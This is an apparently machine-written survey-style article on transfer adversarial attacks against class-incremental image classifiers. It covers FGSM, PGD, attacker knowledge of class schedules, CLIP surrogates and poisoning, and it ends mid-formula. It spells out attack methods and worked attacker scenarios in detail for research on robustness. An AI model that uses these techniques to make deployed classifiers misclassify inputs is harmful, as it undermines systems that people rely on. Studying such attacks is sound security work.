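# Transfer attacks on continual learners when the attacker knows which classes were added at each stage

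## Continual learners and adversarial examples

Class-incremental learning trains a classifier (a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into named classes) in stages. Each stage adds new classes, and the final model should tell all of them apart. This produces a series of related models, one per stage, and an attacker who has an early model may be able to use it to prepare inputs that fool a later one. Some studies of this attack also assume that the attacker knows which classes were added at each stage. The subject combines research on continual learning, which trains models on data that arrive in sequence, with research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong.

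### Learning classes in stages

Ordinary training gives a classifier all its classes and data at once. If a new class appears later, the owner can retrain from scratch, but that requires keeping every old image and repeating the whole computation. Class-incremental learning tries to avoid this. *iCaRL* (Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2016) sets three conditions for a class-incremental method. It must train on a stream in which examples of different classes arrive at different times, provide at any moment a competitive classifier for all the classes seen so far, and keep its memory and computing needs bounded, or growing very slowly, as classes accumulate. The third condition rules out storing everything and retraining.

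The standard toy example uses MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Suppose the learner trains on 0 and 1 in stage 1, 2 and 3 in stage 2, and so on up to 8 and 9 in stage 5. If f_t is the model after stage t, then f_3 should classify any image of a digit from 0 to 5, and only f_5 covers all ten digits. Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, in *GDumb*, describe this order as easy and widely used, but it is only a convention. In *Three types of incremental learning*, van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) assigned the digits to the five stages at random, with a new order for each run.

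The problem is hard because the learner never sees a 1 and a 2 in the same stage but has to tell them apart at the end. In task-incremental learning, an easier variant, the model is given the stage number with each image, so for an image from stage 2 it only has to choose between 2 and 3. A third variant, domain-incremental learning, keeps the same classes in every stage and changes how the inputs look.

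A neural network that trains only on new classes quickly loses the old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Training adjusts weights that all the classes share, and the new images provide no signal for preserving the old answers. When van de Ven and colleagues trained a small network through the five digit stages with no protection against forgetting, its final accuracy was 19.89 percent, about what a network would score if it recognised the last two digits perfectly and no others. The same kind of network reached 98.17 percent when all ten digits were available together.

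### How learners keep old classes

*CSTA* (2025), a paper on learning new classes of video, sorts the main remedies into three families:

- Replay stores some old examples and mixes them into the training data for each new stage. It takes up storage, and the owner may need permission to keep private data.
- Distillation penalises the updated model when its outputs drift away from those of the previous version. The penalty can get in the way of learning the new classes.
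- Expanding networks add new parts to the model as classes arrive, so the model keeps growing.

Replay has an advantage when classes arrive in separate stages. Van de Ven and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier stages. EWC did very well on the task-incremental version of the digit problem but scored only 20.64 percent on the class-incremental version, barely better than no protection. Their explanation is that learning to tell 2 from 3, while preserving the ability to tell 0 from 1, doesn't teach the network anything about telling 1 from 2. Plain replay, with 100 stored images per digit, scored 88.79 percent on the class-incremental version.

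iCaRL did better still in that comparison, at 92.49 percent with the same number of stored images. It combines replay with distillation. Before each update it records the current model's scores for the old classes, and then it trains the network to reproduce those scores while learning the new classes. To classify an image, it averages the features of the stored examples in each class and picks the class whose average lies nearest. The store has a fixed total size, so each class's share shrinks over time: room for 1,000 images means 500 of each digit after stage 1 and 100 of each after stage 5.

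GDumb, short for "greedy sampler and dumb learner", is much cruder. It keeps a class-balanced store of examples and trains a new network from scratch on that store whenever it needs a classifier. f_5 therefore starts with none of f_4's weights, though it is trained on some of the same images. Prabhu and colleagues built GDumb partly as a provocation, and it beat many of the more elaborate methods in the settings they were designed for.

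Caccia, Aljundi and colleagues (2021) found in *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning* that, with ordinary replay, images of a new class tend to land near or between the clusters the network has already formed for old classes, and the first training steps then push those old clusters out of place. ER-ACE (experience replay with asymmetric cross-entropy) addresses this by counting only the incoming classes in the loss on incoming images, so the network learns to separate new classes from old ones only through the replayed images. A related method, ER-AML, applies the same idea to a loss based on distances between examples.

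The name DER belongs to two unrelated methods. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues, 2020) proposed dark experience replay, which stores old images with the raw output scores the model gave them at the time, and penalises the squared distance between those scores and the current ones. *DER* (2021) proposed dynamically expandable representation, which is an expanding network. When new classes arrive, it freezes the existing feature extractor (the part of the network that turns an image into a list of numbers), adds another beside it, and passes the features from both to the classifier, so f_5 still contains the extractor that f_4 used. A drawback, according to *Continual Learning in the Presence of Repetition* (2024), is that every branch has to run for every prediction.

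The two methods abbreviated DER get confused in print. *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists DER among the expanding networks but cites the dark experience replay paper for it. The difference matters to anyone attacking from an old version of the model, because the expanding method keeps old components unchanged, while dark experience replay only pulls the outputs back towards their earlier values.

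### Inputs that fool a model

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it, although the model classified the original correctly. The usual limit on the change is ε, the most by which the attacker may change any single pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). Kim and Lee (2025), in *Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning*, use ε = 0.3 for digits and ε = 8/255, about 0.03, for small colour photographs. A person notices a change of 0.3 at once, although the digit usually stays legible, while a change of 8/255 is hard to see.

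The simplest of the common attacks is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes the image in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its true label, θ the model's parameters, and J the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the loss. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign and moves each pixel by the full ε in that direction. With ε = 0.3, a pixel at 0.5 goes to 0.8 or 0.2.

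One big step can overshoot, since the gradient describes the loss only close to the starting point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one:

x^(τ+1) = Π( x^τ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x^τ, y)) )

The superscript τ is the step number. Π stands for projection, which moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. With ε = 0.3 and steps of 0.03, a pixel that moves in the same direction at every step reaches the limit after ten steps and stays there.

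AutoAttack combines four methods so that researchers do not have to tune each by hand. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes and use different losses. The third, the fast adaptive boundary attack, searches for the smallest change that produces an error. The fourth, Square, repeatedly queries the model and uses no gradients. AutoAttack runs them on each image and returns the first successful adversarial example.

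These formulas describe untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model gives any wrong answer. A 3 may come out as an 8 or a 5, and the attacker does not care which. In a targeted attack only the wrong answer that the attacker chose will do. To turn FGSM into a targeted attack, the attacker replaces the true label with the chosen one and flips the plus sign to a minus, so that the step lowers the loss for the chosen answer:

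x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y_target))

Targeted attacks are harder, since the image has to end up inside one particular region and not merely outside its own.

### Access, transfer and threat models

Computing ∇ₓJ requires the model's parameters. An attacker with white-box access has these parameters and the architecture. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs, but can still attempt a transfer attack. In this attack, the attacker computes the adversarial example on a different model, the surrogate, and then submits it to the target, the model they want to fool. In the digit example, an attacker might use f_3 as the surrogate and f_5 as the target.

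An adversarial input made using a surrogate's gradients often fools other models too, though nothing guarantees this because the gradients are specific to the surrogate. Models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between classes, so a perturbation that crosses one model's boundary may well cross another's. Kim and Lee cite earlier studies in which more similar models showed more transfer, and argue that a continual learner is especially exposed because its later versions develop from its earlier ones. That argument is weaker for GDumb, whose successive versions share an architecture and some data but no trained weights.

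Whether such an attack is a realistic danger depends on the threat model, the statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In Liu and colleagues' threat model, the attacker wants a single perturbation that makes f_1 and every later version assign any test image to one chosen class. The attacker has f_1 and the names of all the classes the model will ever learn, but neither the training data nor any information about how the owner updates the model. The attacker can prepare the perturbation using public images of other classes and a public model that links images to text, then add it to images within the limit ε. A 90% success rate would be alarming if the attacker had only public data, but unsurprising if the attacker had the model's current weights.

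Adversarial examples change a model's inputs while it is in use, whereas poisoning changes its training data, so the two attacks also require different capabilities. A continual learner trains again at every stage, which gives an attacker repeated chances to poison it. For that reason, Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020), in *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners*, considered poisoning the typical choice against such systems.

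### The first attacks on continual learners

Umer and colleagues attacked a network that used EWC to learn five digit tasks one after another. In every task after the first, they added a small grey square to 1 percent of the training images and gave those images a false label. Afterwards the network still scored about 98 percent on clean images from the first task, but accuracy fell to 69 percent when half of that task's test images had the square. This happened even though they had not altered the first task's training data. EWC, which protects against forgetting, had also preserved the false association. Around the same time, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2020) asked in *Attacking Lifelong Learning Models with Gradient Reversion* whether A-GEM, a method that uses stored examples to steer each update, keeps its performance under adversarial attack.

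Kim and Lee nevertheless credit *Susceptibility of Continual Learning Against Adversarial Attacks* (Khan, Zaidi and colleagues, 2022) with first demonstrating the adversarial vulnerability of continual learners. Given the 2020 work, this can be true at most for attacks that alter inputs while the model is in use. Khan and colleagues did broaden the evidence by testing eight continual-learning methods on MNIST with FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces the desired error. They ran each experiment 20 times.

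Only one of the eight, iCaRL, was tested on class-incremental learning, in nine stages, with two digits in the first and one more in each of the rest. Its accuracy on clean images was 90.4 percent. For untargeted attacks, the reported figures are 0.5 percent for FGSM, 3.7 for PGD and 0.1 for Carlini-Wagner. The caption describes these as decreases in accuracy, but they make sense only as the accuracy that remained. A fall of half a point would mean that the attack had failed, and Khan and colleagues conclude that the attacks succeeded. The targeted Carlini-Wagner figure, 10.0 percent, supports this reading. If an attack always worked and the attacker tried each digit in turn as the target, accuracy would be about 10 percent, because images of the target digit are already classified correctly.

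Khan and colleagues' task-incremental results are harder to interpret. For six of the seven methods in that table, the untargeted Carlini-Wagner figure is identical to the clean accuracy. The attack therefore either reduced accuracy to zero or had no effect, depending on whether the column shows the accuracy lost or the accuracy remaining. Only the iCaRL result bears on class-incremental learning, and it comes from a single method on an easy dataset. They also report that, across their experiments, tasks from early stages were easier to attack than recent ones.

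They used Foolbox, an open-source library of attacks, to generate their adversarial examples directly on the current model, without a surrogate. Kim and Lee point out that the defences other researchers proposed over the next few years kept to the same setting, in which the attacker computes the perturbation on the current model and doesn't use older versions.

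## What the attacker is assumed to know

Kim and Lee test whether adversarial inputs made on the model from an earlier stage fool the final model. They describe their attacker's knowledge in one sentence, which assumes that "the classes added in each stage are known to the adversary". The attacker therefore knows the class schedule, meaning which classes the model learns at each stage. The attacker also has f_a, the model after some earlier stage a, but Kim and Lee include this in the definition of the attack and do not list it as an assumption.

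In the threat model described earlier, Liu and colleagues give the attacker f_1 and the names of all the classes, but not the stage at which each class arrives.

Both papers give the attacker both a model and information about classes, so we can't tell from a high success rate which of the two mattered. Research on poisoning has had a similar problem. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) criticizes "hidden assumptions" in attacks on continual learners, and lists access to data and access to the model separately. Four of the six earlier attacks it compares need the trained model. The paper's own attacker has no model, knows nothing about the other stages, and doesn't know when the owner will train on the poisoned data.

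For attacks on a model's inputs, it helps to separate six items. If the attacker's copy is f_3 of the digit classifier, they are:

- the classes known so far (0 to 5)
- the order in which they came (0 and 1, then 2 and 3, then 4 and 5)
- the classes still to come (6 to 9)
- the update timing (when the owner trains or releases f_4 and f_5)
- the weights of an earlier model (f_3 itself)
- the training method and data (for example, iCaRL and the images it trained on)

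| Item | Kim and Lee | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Classes known so far | Yes | Yes |
| Order in which they came | Yes | Only what f_1 shows: which classes came first |
| Classes still to come | Unclear | Yes |
| Update timing | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Weights of an earlier model | Yes, from any earlier stage | Yes, but only f_1 |
| Training method and data | Not mentioned, though the attack uses labelled test images | No, but the attacker has public images and a public image-text model |

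The "unclear" entry comes from the words "each stage". Taken literally, they include the stages after a, so Kim and Lee's attacker would also know the future classes, but the attack doesn't use that knowledge. In some deployments nobody could know the future classes. Rebuffi and colleagues point out that iCaRL needs no advance information about which classes will come or how many. An owner who adds classes as the need arises may have no complete list, and Liu and colleagues' attacker would then know more than the owner.

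### Four attackers of the digit classifier

Suppose the digit classifier has reached stage 3 and four people want to prepare images that will fool its later versions. Ada has a copy of f_3 but doesn't know what its numbered outputs stand for. Ben has the names of all ten classes but no model. Clara has both f_3 and the names. Dan has everything Clara has and also learns, before f_4 is released, that it will add the classes 6 and 7.

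Ada's position is plausible. In *Can this Model Also Recognize Dogs?*, Kahana, Nathan and colleagues (2025) examined the documentation of 1.2 million models on Hugging Face, a public repository. Over 30 percent had no description page, and another 28.9 percent had an empty page or an unfilled template.

Suppose Ada wants the later models to misread a particular image of a 3. She runs it through f_3 and sees that the fourth of the six outputs has the highest score. FGSM and PGD need a label y to compute the loss, but the label only has to identify one of the model's outputs, so she can use "fourth output". She computes the gradient of that loss and changes the pixels so that the fourth score falls relative to the others. With PGD she repeats this step, 40 times if she uses Kim and Lee's settings for digits. She then keeps the altered image until she can submit it to f_4 or f_5.

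Using the model's own prediction in place of the true label is an established technique. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio recommend it in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), though for a different reason. Their model, trained on one-step adversarial images made with the true labels, learned to recognise the alteration itself and so scored higher on altered images than on clean ones. The effect disappeared when they made the images without the true labels.

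Ada does need names for a targeted attack, because she has to know which output means "5" before she can aim for it. She can work this out with labelled digits, which anyone can download:

1. She runs 100 images of each digit through f_3 and records which output scores highest.
2. Most of the 3s land on the fourth output, most of the 5s on the sixth, and so on, until she has a digit for every output.
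3. The digits 6 to 9 have no output of their own. f_3 still has to put each 7 somewhere, perhaps with the 1s. She compares the scores and gives the output to the digit that fits it best.

The attacker now knows the six classes added so far. If she guesses that the owner wants the model to read all ten digits, she can also work out the four still to come.

Ben can't start by computing a gradient, because he has no model. He can't work out which pixels to change just from knowing that the classes are called "zero" to "nine", but he can use those names to decide what classifier to train. He can then collect labelled digits, train his own classifier and attack that, which makes his attack an ordinary black-box transfer attack.

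Ben could also use a public model as a surrogate. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker much like him, with the full class list, public images from other classes, a basic understanding of the task, and CLIP, a public model that places pictures and text in a common space. The attacker adds a perturbation to a public picture, say of a fish, and measures the direction in which the picture moves in CLIP's space. He also computes the directions from the word "fish" to the name of the target class and to each of the other class names. He then adjusts the perturbation until the picture's movement lines up better with the target direction than with the others. Repeating this over many pictures produces a single perturbation meant for any image. In tests across 85 models, it pushed up to 99.4 percent of images into the chosen class on CIFAR-10, a set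 of small photographs in ten classes, and up to 85.1 percent on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Even as best cases, these rates are high for an attacker who has never seen the target model or its training data.

Clara can skip Ada's labelling exercise and choose a target immediately. If she wants later models to read a 3 as a 5, f_3 gives her the gradient. If she wants them to read it as a 7, f_3 doesn't directly help, because the targeted loss is −log p₇, where p₇ is the probability the model gives to "7", and f_3 has no output for that class. She could use CLIP for the class names f_3 lacks, which is roughly how Liu and colleagues use the full list. She could also copy f_3, add four outputs, train the copy on public images of 6 to 9 and use it as her surrogate. Kluss and Bunzel (2026), in *Catastrophic Learning*, train a copy on upcoming classes this way for a poisoning attack, where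 knowing a future class matters much more. Clara's copy will resemble f_5 only as far as her images and training method resemble the owner's.

Dan's extra knowledge doesn't help with an untargeted attack on the 3 if he computes it on f_3, because the loss doesn't include 6 or 7. If Ada, Clara and Dan start from the same image with the same settings, and f_3 classifies that image correctly, all three get the same altered image. Dan's knowledge helps only if he uses more than f_3. Before the release, he can train a copy on 6 and 7 alone, which should bring it closer to f_4 than Clara's ten-digit copy.

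### What an attacker can read from the weights

Ada had labelled digits, but an attacker without labelled images can automate the naming. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) describes a method for finding what individual units of an image network respond to, and tests it on output units, whose correct label is the class name. The method runs a set of unlabelled images through the network and records how strongly each unit responds to each image. CLIP then scores how well each candidate word fits each image, and each unit gets the word whose scores best match its responses.

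The method correctly named 95 percent of the outputs of a network trained on ImageNet when the candidates were the 1,000 true class names and the images came from ImageNet's validation set. The figure fell to 46.2 percent with images from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 other classes. Even with those images, the method identified 46 of 118 dog breeds, although CIFAR-100 contains no dogs, according to Oikarinen and Weng.

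The 95 percent figure applies when the attacker already has the right names among the candidates and only has to match them to the model's outputs. When Oikarinen and Weng used 20,000 common English words as candidates instead, the average similarity between the chosen and true names dropped from 0.97 to 0.53, where 1 means identical. With such a list, an attacker might learn that an output relates to some kind of bird, but not which species.

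Kahana and colleagues work in the opposite direction, starting from a word and searching a collection of unlabelled outputs for one that matches it. Their collection held 1,500 models with more than 85,000 outputs, whereas Ada has only six outputs to search. The top result was correct 43.8 percent of the time in that collection, against 0.1 percent for random guessing, and 34 percent of the time on 71 real models from Hugging Face.

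The order in which classes arrived is harder to recover, unless the attacker holds two versions, such as f_2 and f_3, and can see which outputs are new. With f_3 alone, the attacker can still find a clue in the last layer, which has a separate weight vector for each class. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Maintaining Discrimination and Fairness in Class Incremental Learning*, trained a network on CIFAR-100 in five stages of 20 classes and measured the length (norm) of each class's vector. The lengths were roughly equal after the first stage, but after every later stage the newest classes had much longer vectors than the others. *Free-Flow Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) describes the same mismatch and attributes it to new-class weights being trained mainly on the current data, while old-class weights get only limited replay or distillation.

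Ada could therefore measure her six vectors and guess that the two longest belong to the digits of stage 3. This tells her about the latest stage and little about the order of the earlier ones. The owner may also have removed the clue, since the uneven lengths bias the model towards new classes and owners have a reason to correct them. Zhao and colleagues multiply every new vector by

γ = (average length of old vectors) / (average length of new vectors)

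If the old vectors average 1 and the new ones 2, γ is 0.5 and both groups end up with an average of 1.

The position of an output is also a poor guide to when its class was added. A user of Avalanche, the software library that Kim and Lee used, reported in the GitHub discussion *IncrementalClassifier model not adapting correctly* that the network had the wrong number of outputs after each stage. The first stage contained classes 5 and 6. Someone replied that labels need not arrive in order, so the library had made room for seven classes, 0 to 6, and masked the ones it hadn't seen.

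Training order can also leave traces in language models. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned a language model in six stages, each about a different set of people under invented names. A simple classifier using the model's internal activations could distinguish first-stage names from last-stage names with over 90 percent accuracy, and it worked on names it had not been trained on. Neighbouring stages were harder to separate. To train such a classifier, an attacker would need examples whose stage they already knew. Whether it would work on a small image network is an open question.

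### Why Kim and Lee need the assumption

Kim and Lee don't say why they grant the attacker the class schedule, but the reason may be the test set D₁:ₜ, which they define in the next sentence as the test images of all classes from stage 1 to stage t. When they attack with f_a, they count successes only on images in D₁:ₐ. An attack from f_3 on f_5 would therefore use images of 0 to 5 and leave out 6 to 9, although f_5 was also trained on those digits.

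The restriction makes sense because their loss uses the true label, and f_3 can't compute a loss for the label "7". Using the predicted label, as Ada does, wouldn't solve this. If f_3 classifies a 7 as a 1, the attack moves the image away from f_3's class 1, but f_5 might still classify it as a 7, perhaps with more confidence than before.

In the experiment, Kim and Lee use the schedule to select the images, so they only need to know whether a class had arrived by stage a. D₁:₃ is the same whether classes 0 and 1 came before or after classes 2 and 3. Ada can use f_3 to work out which classes had arrived by stage 3, as she did above.

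The experiment also gives the attacker labelled test images from the benchmark the owner trained on, which the sentence about classes doesn't mention. For digits this hardly matters, because a real attacker would usually start from their own image and could see what it shows. In a specialised field, such as medical scans, suitable images may be harder to get than the class names.

### Which item carries the attack

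An untargeted attack across stages owes nearly all of its success to access to the earlier model's weights, and knowing the class schedule adds little. The argument for this has four premises, each with a weak point.

Class names don't provide gradients, so a gradient-based attack also needs a model, though not necessarily an earlier version of the target. Xu and colleagues' attacker has the class names but no version of the target, and gets gradients from CLIP. In Liu and colleagues' tests of targeted attacks, this method beat a plain gradient attack on f_1 by 32 percent to 22 percent on CIFAR-100, but lost by 2 percent to 21 percent on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. A class list and CLIP can therefore be more useful than an old model, or almost useless. Attackers can also do without gradients by querying the target repeatedly, but Xu and colleagues report that a targeted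 attack usually takes 5,000 to 50,000 queries when the attacker sees only the model's final answers.

**Anyone who holds f_a can find out which classes it knows.** This claim is least certain for specialised fields. Oikarinen and Weng warn that their method may fail on tasks such as classifying astronomical images, and Kahana and colleagues' test images include no medical concepts. iCaRL raises a different difficulty. It classifies an image by comparing it with stored examples and uses the network's output nodes only in training, so a copy of the network without those examples is not the complete classifier. The copy still has one output node per class, and an attacker can compute gradients through these nodes. If the copy includes the stored examples, the attacker can name the classes by looking at them, since they are ordinary images sorted by class.

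**An untargeted attack works without class names if f_a classifies the image correctly.** Suppose f_3 misclassifies a 3 as a 5. Ada's attack then moves the image away from "5" and may move it towards "3", the answer she wanted to avoid. Clara knows which output means "3", so she can enter the true label. Names help more when the earlier model makes many mistakes, as continual learners often do on their older classes.

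Class order, future classes and update timing don't enter the loss, but knowing the order and timing could help an attacker choose what to attack and when. Khan and colleagues reported that tasks from early stages were easier to attack than recent ones, so an attacker who is free to pick the class could use the schedule to pick an old one. Kim and Lee report that surrogates from stages closer to the target generally transfer better, and knowing the update dates would help an attacker judge whether f_3 is one stage out of date or two. Kim and Lee give every attacker the schedule, so how much either kind of knowledge would add to the success rate is unknown.

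## How this differs from a black-box transfer attack

Kim and Lee call their attack black-box because the attacker can't see inside the current model. They add that it differs from ordinary transfer because the adversarial input passes between successive versions of one model rather than between separate models. Both points are fair, but Kim and Lee don't measure the difference in their experiments. They compare an attack from each earlier version with a direct attack on the final model, but never with an attack from a surrogate trained separately on the same classes. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the success comes from having an old version of the target and how much the attacker could have achieved with any competent digit classifier. GDumb comes closest to providing this comparison, because it trains every version from scratch.

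*Defense That Attacks* (2025) gives a typical definition of the ordinary transfer attacker. The attacker can't query the target while preparing the attack, but the definition doesn't restrict where the surrogate comes from. The surrogate could be an old version of the target, a public model trained on the same photographs, or a model trained on none of the target's classes.

### What black-box attackers have to work with

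Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 black-box attacks and sorted them by what the attacker has. (The title is short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey paper.) Their taxonomy has four dimensions:

- Query access is the ability to send trial inputs to the target and adjust the attack in response. Someone writing malware to get past a company's filter may have no way to test it there first.
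- Feedback is what the target returns for each query: only the winning label, scores for the few likeliest classes, or scores for every class.
- Data quality is the overlap between the attacker's data and the target's training data, in the images, the labels or both. It can be absent, partial or complete.
- Data quantity is whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model.

Suya and colleagues treat pretrained surrogates separately because an attacker who downloads a finished model may need no data but still benefits from the data used to train it. They record the data quantity as zero and judge the data quality by the surrogate's training data.

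They call "no overlap" the setting closest to real-world APIs, through which companies let outsiders query a model, because companies usually keep their training data secret. Later they say that a slightly different attacker, who has plenty of data that only loosely resembles the target's, is perhaps the most relevant in practice. They found no transfer attack designed for that attacker. Researchers studying attacks without queries had concentrated on complete overlap.

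Suya and colleagues also show why it matters to compare attackers with the same resources. ODS-RGF, an attack that uses surrogates, had looked better than the Square attack, which uses none. When they gave Square the same four surrogates to find a starting point, its average number of queries fell from 2,317 to 117, compared with 1,242 for ODS-RGF. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) makes the same point about attacks that steal models, and distinguishes 24 combinations of attacker knowledge. A comparison between a cross-stage attack and a published black-box attack also needs to account for differences in the attackers' resources and knowledge.

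Clara has f_3 and the names of all ten digits, and she wants to fool f_5. She sends no queries, so she gets no feedback from f_5. Her pretrained surrogate, f_3, learned from the owner's images of 0 to 5, but f_5 also covers 6 to 9, so their training data overlap only partially. In this taxonomy, her attack falls in the same category as four of the surveyed papers.

The attacker fits poorly into this taxonomy because it classifies surrogates by their training data, not by their relationship to the target. An unrelated classifier trained on public images of classes 0 to 5 would go in the same category as the surrogate f_3, even if the target f_5 started from f_3's weights.

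The attacker's category also changes as the owner updates the model, even if she only keeps her copy of f_3. While f_3 is the current model, she has white-box access to the target. Once the owner releases f_4, she becomes a black-box attacker whose surrogate covers six of the target's eight classes, and after f_5 it covers six of ten.

### Targets that change

Suya and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Their taxonomy covers attacks on a model in use and "does not capture dynamically changing, possibly poisoned, target models". They mention this limitation while discussing attackers who also interfere with training, but it applies equally when a model's owner only adds classes.

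*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), doesn't fill the gap. It divides attackers into white-box, with full knowledge of the system; black-box, with little or none; and gray-box, with something in between. Its gray-box examples include an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters, and one who knows the parameters but not the training data. Clara matches neither example, because the parameters she knows are out of date. The taxonomy also places attacks on a model's inputs at the deployment stage, when the model "is already trained", and its account of transfer has no step in which the owner updates the target after the attacker has prepared the input. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks in computer vision, uses the same three levels.

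Some papers include a fixed target model in their definition of an attack. *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors* (2025) defines evasion attacks, which alter inputs, "under the assumption that the training procedure and model parameters remain unchanged". Fenaux and Kerschbaum's survey *SoK* (2024) proposes a formal game as a standard for such attacks. In this game, the defender trains the model once, at the start, and the attacker then works against that model.

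A cross-stage attacker is hard to classify because of the order of moves. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) describes white-box and query attacks as games in which the defender moves first and the attacker responds. In a transfer attack, both move at once, since neither adapts to the other. Clara is in both situations, because she responds to f_3, which she has seen, but has to guess about f_5, which doesn't exist yet.

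*Beyond Crash* (2026) studies adversarial patches that hijack self-driving cars. Its black-box attacker has a copy of the driving model, but the victim's car may run a different one because of a software update. The patch transferred well in the experiment, but the victim models came from another variant with a different architecture, so the test is closer to ordinary transfer than to an attack from an earlier version.

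An older framework can accommodate a changing target with little strain. Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, assume that the attacker doesn't know the target, only a set of models F that contains it. F can be as broad as every network of a certain type or as narrow as the target alone. The attacker trains a generator g, a network that produces adversarial images, against the hardest model in the set to fool:

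max over g, min over f in F, of E[ ℓ( f(g(x, y, z)), y ) ]

Here x is an image, y its true label, z random noise and ℓ the loss, and E is the average over images and noise. For Clara, F would be the set of models the owner could produce from f_3 by adding classes. She can't train them all, but she could train several copies of f_3 with different guesses about the new classes and the update method, then look for a perturbation that fools all of them. Bose and colleagues didn't design the framework for continual learners, and they assume the attacker has a dataset similar to the target's training data, which Clara may lack for the new classes.

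### The dataset that both models share

Early black-box attackers knew less about their targets than most transfer attackers do today. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) assumed an attacker who could see only the target's outputs and knew neither its architecture nor its training data. Such attackers built a surrogate by querying the target and training on its outputs. As pretrained models became widely available, researchers could skip the queries and use two public models trained on the same benchmark, such as ImageNet, with one as the surrogate and the other as the target.

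Researchers who evaluate transfer attacks assume, usually without saying so, that the attacker's surrogate was trained on exactly the same dataset as the target. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021) call this a "glaring weakness" in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*. A real attacker may have no access to that dataset, so the published success rates are probably too optimistic.

Models trained on the same dataset also share a label space. If the surrogate and the target both learned the standard ImageNet classes, output 207 means "golden retriever" in both, so an attacker who wants the target to predict "golden retriever" aims for output 207 on the surrogate. The standard transfer attacker therefore knows every class the target can predict. Kim and Lee's assumption that the attacker knows the classes looks unusual partly because they state it explicitly. Beyond the usual assumption,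 they assume the attacker knows the stage at which each class was added.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum's survey describes how much information "black-box" attackers have received. In the original tests of PGD, one such attacker used an independently trained copy of the target network, which required the target's architecture, training data and training procedure. In the survey's ImageNet results, a transfer attacker with the training data and procedure made undefended models misclassify 93.48 percent of images on average, compared with 97.82 percent for a related attack that used the target's own parameters. Both figures include the roughly 25 percent of images that the models misclassified without any attack. Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that information about the data and training can make up for much of what the attacker doesn't know about the model.

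Recent work still makes this assumption. In *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026), the attacker has no access of any kind to the target but has the labelled training set. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) treats the need for closely matching training data as a drawback of transfer attacks.

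Research on "no-box" attacks, which allow no queries, has relaxed the assumption about the attacker's data. Bose and colleagues require only data similar to the target's training set. In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, Li, Guo and Chen (2020) give the attacker much less, at most 20 images from two classes and no pretrained model. Because so few images can't train an ordinary classifier, they train a network to turn every image of a class into one chosen example of that class, which forces it to learn what separates the two classes. With ten face images for each attack, they cut the accuracy of a commercial celebrity-recognition system from 100 percent to 15.4 percent.

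These attackers still use images from the same kind of data as the target's. Inkawhich and colleagues point out that the attacker and target therefore share the same label space.

### Attacking a model with different classes

Inkawhich and colleagues also remove the shared classes. Their attacker has a surrogate that shares no classes with the target, and wants the target to predict one particular wrong class. This is difficult because the surrogate has no output for that class.

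The attacker runs a limited number of images from each of the surrogate's classes through the target. The target has no correct answer for these images, so it assigns each one to whichever of its classes fits best. The attacker records the results in a class correspondence matrix, with a row for each surrogate class and a column for each target class. If the target labels most lizards "snake", the lizard-snake entry is high. The attacker needs only the top label for each image and has to do this only once. The patterns stayed much the same across target architectures and were mostly intuitive, so Inkawhich and colleagues think an attentive attacker could guess some of them without any queries.

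Next, the attacker looks up a proxy class, which is a surrogate class that corresponds strongly to the class they want the target to output. For example, to make the target output "snake", the attacker changes an image so that the surrogate classifies it as "lizard", and hopes that the same changes make the target classify it as "snake".

Inkawhich and colleagues compare two ways of making the changes. The output-layer attack is a targeted version of the familiar gradient attacks. It looks for a perturbation δ that minimises the surrogate's loss for the proxy class:

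min over δ of H( f(x + δ), y_proxy )

where H is the cross-entropy, which is small when the surrogate f is confident that the image belongs to the proxy class. The feature-layer attack works on the surrogate's intermediate layers. For each chosen layer ℓ, the attacker trains a small extra classifier that looks at the layer's activations, f_ℓ(x), and estimates the probability that the image belongs to the proxy class. The attack then maximises the average, over the chosen layers, of

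p( y_proxy | f_ℓ(x + δ) ) + η · ‖f_ℓ(x + δ) − f_ℓ(x)‖ / ‖f_ℓ(x)‖

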